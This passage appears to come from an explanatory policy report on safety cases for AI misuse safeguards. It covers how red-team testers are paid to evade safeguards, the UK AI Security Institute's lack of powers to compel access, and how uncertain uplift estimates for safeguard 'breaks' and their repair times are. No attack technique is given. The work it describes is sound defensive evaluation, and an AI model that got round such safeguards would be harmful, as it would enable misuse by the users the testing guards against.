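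Testers may also have reasons not to try hard. Employees who own company shares could lose money by delaying a release, and any tester may get bored after months without a success. Clymer and colleagues would exclude shareholders, pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for successful evasion, and drop contractors who do much worse than the others. They would pay bounty participants only for successes. These incentives should increase effort, but the developer still chooses the requests, the experts and the threshold.

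Government testers have less reason to favor the developer, but they may not get access to its models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A tester in that position has some reason to avoid offending the companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this lack of power among the gaps in British regulation, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to help companies develop good practice and says it does not seek to mandate requirements.

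### Soft numbers and false confidence

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Nobody knows whether novices make 5 serious attempts a year or 80. In the invented example, that range would put the expected number of successes with 14-day breaks between 0.04 and 0.68.

Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. Closing breaks in 2 days instead of 14 reduces the expected successes by 35 percent whether there are 5 attempts or 80, because the number of attempts multiplies both results equally. The same is true of the damage per success. A developer can therefore use uncertain estimates to compare two ways of reducing risk. But a safety case is supposed to support a decision about whether the risk is below a fixed threshold, which is much harder because the answer depends on those estimates.

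A precise result can also distract people from the chance that the whole argument is wrong. Suppose that the calculation gives 0.11 successes a year, but there is a 10 percent chance that experts have overlooked something basic and the true figure is 1, as it would be without controls. The expected number is then

0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.20

Half of the total comes from doubt about the argument. If developers repaired breaks instantly instead of in two days, the total would fall by less than 0.01, while halving the doubt would lower it by about 0.045. Developers may still prefer to work on repair times, because they can measure the improvement.

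Clymer and colleagues think that an uncertain model is generally better than none, but that a developer should be cautious when the decision depends on the model's details. They also warn that if every estimate is pessimistic, the evaluations may produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Their case for using numbers is fairly strong, because a developer who decides without a model still has to assume something about how many people will attack and how long they will persist. Writing the assumption down lets others dispute it. The UK institute recommends giving the full justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. Reviewers could then put their own estimates into the calculation and see whether the decision to deploy would change.
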